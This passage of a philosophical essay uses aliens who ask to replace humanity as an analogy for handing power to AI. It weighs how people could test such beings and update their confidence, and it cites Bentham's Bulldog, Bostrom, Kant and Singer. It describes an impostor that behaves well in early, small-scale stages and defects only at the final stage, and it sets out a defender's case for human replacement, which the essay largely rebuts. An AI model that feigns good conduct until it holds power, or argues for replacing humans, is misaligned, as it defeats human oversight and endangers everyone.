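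Bentham's Bulldog recommends testing AIs on small decisions first. He also suggests that an early transfer of power include a legal process, much like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take that power back. The process would work only if humans kept enough power to enforce it and enough independent judgment to know when to use it.

Success in the early stages may not carry over to the last one, because an impostor has most to gain by waiting. Suppose it could gain 1 by cheating while it runs the city, but people would then dismiss it. If it has a 50 per cent chance of reaching a final stage worth 1,000 to it, it would give up 500 on average by cheating now. Its good conduct in the city would therefore be almost no evidence of what it would do at the end. People would learn more from stages in which an impostor had a lot to gain by cheating at once, but they would also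 have a lot to lose in those stages.

Honest aliens could fail at the last stage too, since they might run a city well and still be wrong about whether a galaxy is better without humans. The last stage also can't be tested on a small scale. The aliens could remove one town as a trial, but its people would still be dead if the trial failed, and the survivors still could not observe whether a world without humans was better.

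Humanity could also disappear gradually, by having fewer children. People could then reconsider for several decades, and nobody would have to die early. This would be safer than sudden removal, but each generation would be smaller and less able to change course against the aliens' wishes. At some point the remaining people could no longer restore the population, and they might not know in advance when.

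### The proposal as evidence

The proposal itself would also be evidence about whether the aliens are benevolent. Suppose people are 95 per cent confident that they are before hearing it. Suppose also that benevolent beings would propose removing humanity 0.1 per cent of the time, and other beings 10 per cent of the time. The initial odds of benevolence are 19 to 1, and the proposal has a likelihood ratio of 0.001 / 0.1 = 1/100. The new odds are 0.19 to 1, so confidence falls to about 16 per cent.

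Kant took a stronger view of a similar case. Bernard explains that Kant thought Abraham was wrong to obey the command to sacrifice his son Isaac. Kant held that a voice commanding something contrary to the moral law could not be God's. This amounts to saying there is zero probability that a good God would give such a command, so no earlier confidence could outweigh it. If the probability is 0.1 per cent instead, the proposal is strong evidence against benevolence, but other evidence can outweigh it.

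The result depends on all three numbers:

| Confidence before | Benevolent beings propose removal | Other beings propose removal | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 10% | 16% |
| 95% | 1% | 10% | 66% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1% | 66% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10% | 91% |

A defender of the aliens could say that 0.1 per cent is too low because it reflects a human belief, which the aliens dispute, that removal is hardly ever right. If one in ten species like ours were beyond reform, benevolent beings might propose removal 10 per cent of the time, and the proposal would be no evidence either way. Singer, who could hardly imagine a fair-minded judge reaching this verdict, would probably defend a low figure. But he was relying on human moral judgment, as anyone estimating the figure would have to.

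The defender could also say that 10 per cent is too high, because only a sincere being would make such a shocking request openly. An impostor that still needed people's trust would be foolish to alarm them, and one that no longer needed it could remove them without asking. This argument has some force against a cunning impostor, but the other beings also include some that are indifferent to humans and see no reason to hide it, and impostors that think they have won enough trust to risk asking. Asking is better evidence of sincerity if the aliens could easily have acted without permission and would accept a refusal.

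Even on the original figures, the aliens could regain people's confidence by making two independent sacrifices. If each were nine times as likely from a benevolent being as from any other, confidence in the aliens' benevolence would rise from 16 to about 94 per cent. People would still need to know whether the aliens were right. And if people let promised gains reduce the confidence they require, they might not wait for the sacrifices, because a promised gain of 1,000 would require only 8 per cent and they would already have 16.

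### Whether human rule has to pass the same test

A defender of the aliens can reply that nobody has verified that human rule is benevolent either. Bentham's Bulldog quotes a challenge to name one past society that did not practise systematic discrimination, start unnecessary wars or approve of torture. He thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first to avoid terrible moral mistakes. He points out that most people have hardly thought about wild animal suffering, and fears that humans may one day mistreat enormous numbers of conscious digital minds. People who demand 95 per cent confidence in the aliens might struggle to justify that much confidence in humanity.

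Waiting also harms people. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, from disease, ageing and other causes. He adds that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. The Pennsylvania Quakers took 88 years after the Germantown petition to bar their members from owning slaves, and enslaved people suffered because of that caution.

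This reply is right that human rule deserves no special credit just because it is already in place. But the threshold already allows for that, because *G* and *L* compare the aliens' plan with what would happen under humans. If human rule is worse than people suppose, humans have less to lose and more to gain. With *L* at 30 and *G* at 70, they would need only just over 30 per cent confidence. The defender would have to show that those figures were correct, again with evidence that did not come only from the aliens.

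The two choices also differ in how easily people could correct a mistake. If humans refuse, they or their descendants can usually accept later, provided they have not destroyed themselves or done permanent harm to others in the meantime. Critics object that handing power to AI is irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog answers that keeping it in human hands could be irreversible too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He doubts that leaving power with humans, who might later hand it to AI, is obviously safer than giving it to AI, which might later hand it back. This is a fair point about who should govern, but it does not apply to removing humans, since none would be left to take the power back.

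The aliens could save most of the victims of delay by sharing cures, so those deaths are also no reason to accept removal. People should therefore compare removal with the best reversible help the aliens could give, rather than with doing nothing. If that help would achieve 9 of the 10 units of gain, removal would add only 1. With *L* still at 90, people would need about 99 per cent confidence. The burden of proof is heavier for removal because a less drastic option might do nearly as much good, and this is true whichever species is in charge.

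The defender's case for replacement is strongest if removing humans is the only way to save their victims. If humans cause terrible suffering to other creatures and cannot be reformed, each year of further study prolongs that suffering, and the creatures have not agreed to wait. Humans who asked for better evidence would then have to say what they were trying to find out, how long it should take, and which results would change their minds. Bostrom observes that the value of safety tests depends on whether decision-makers will let the results affect what they do. If humans would refuse replacement whatever they learned, further study would prolong the creatures' suffering without affecting the decision.
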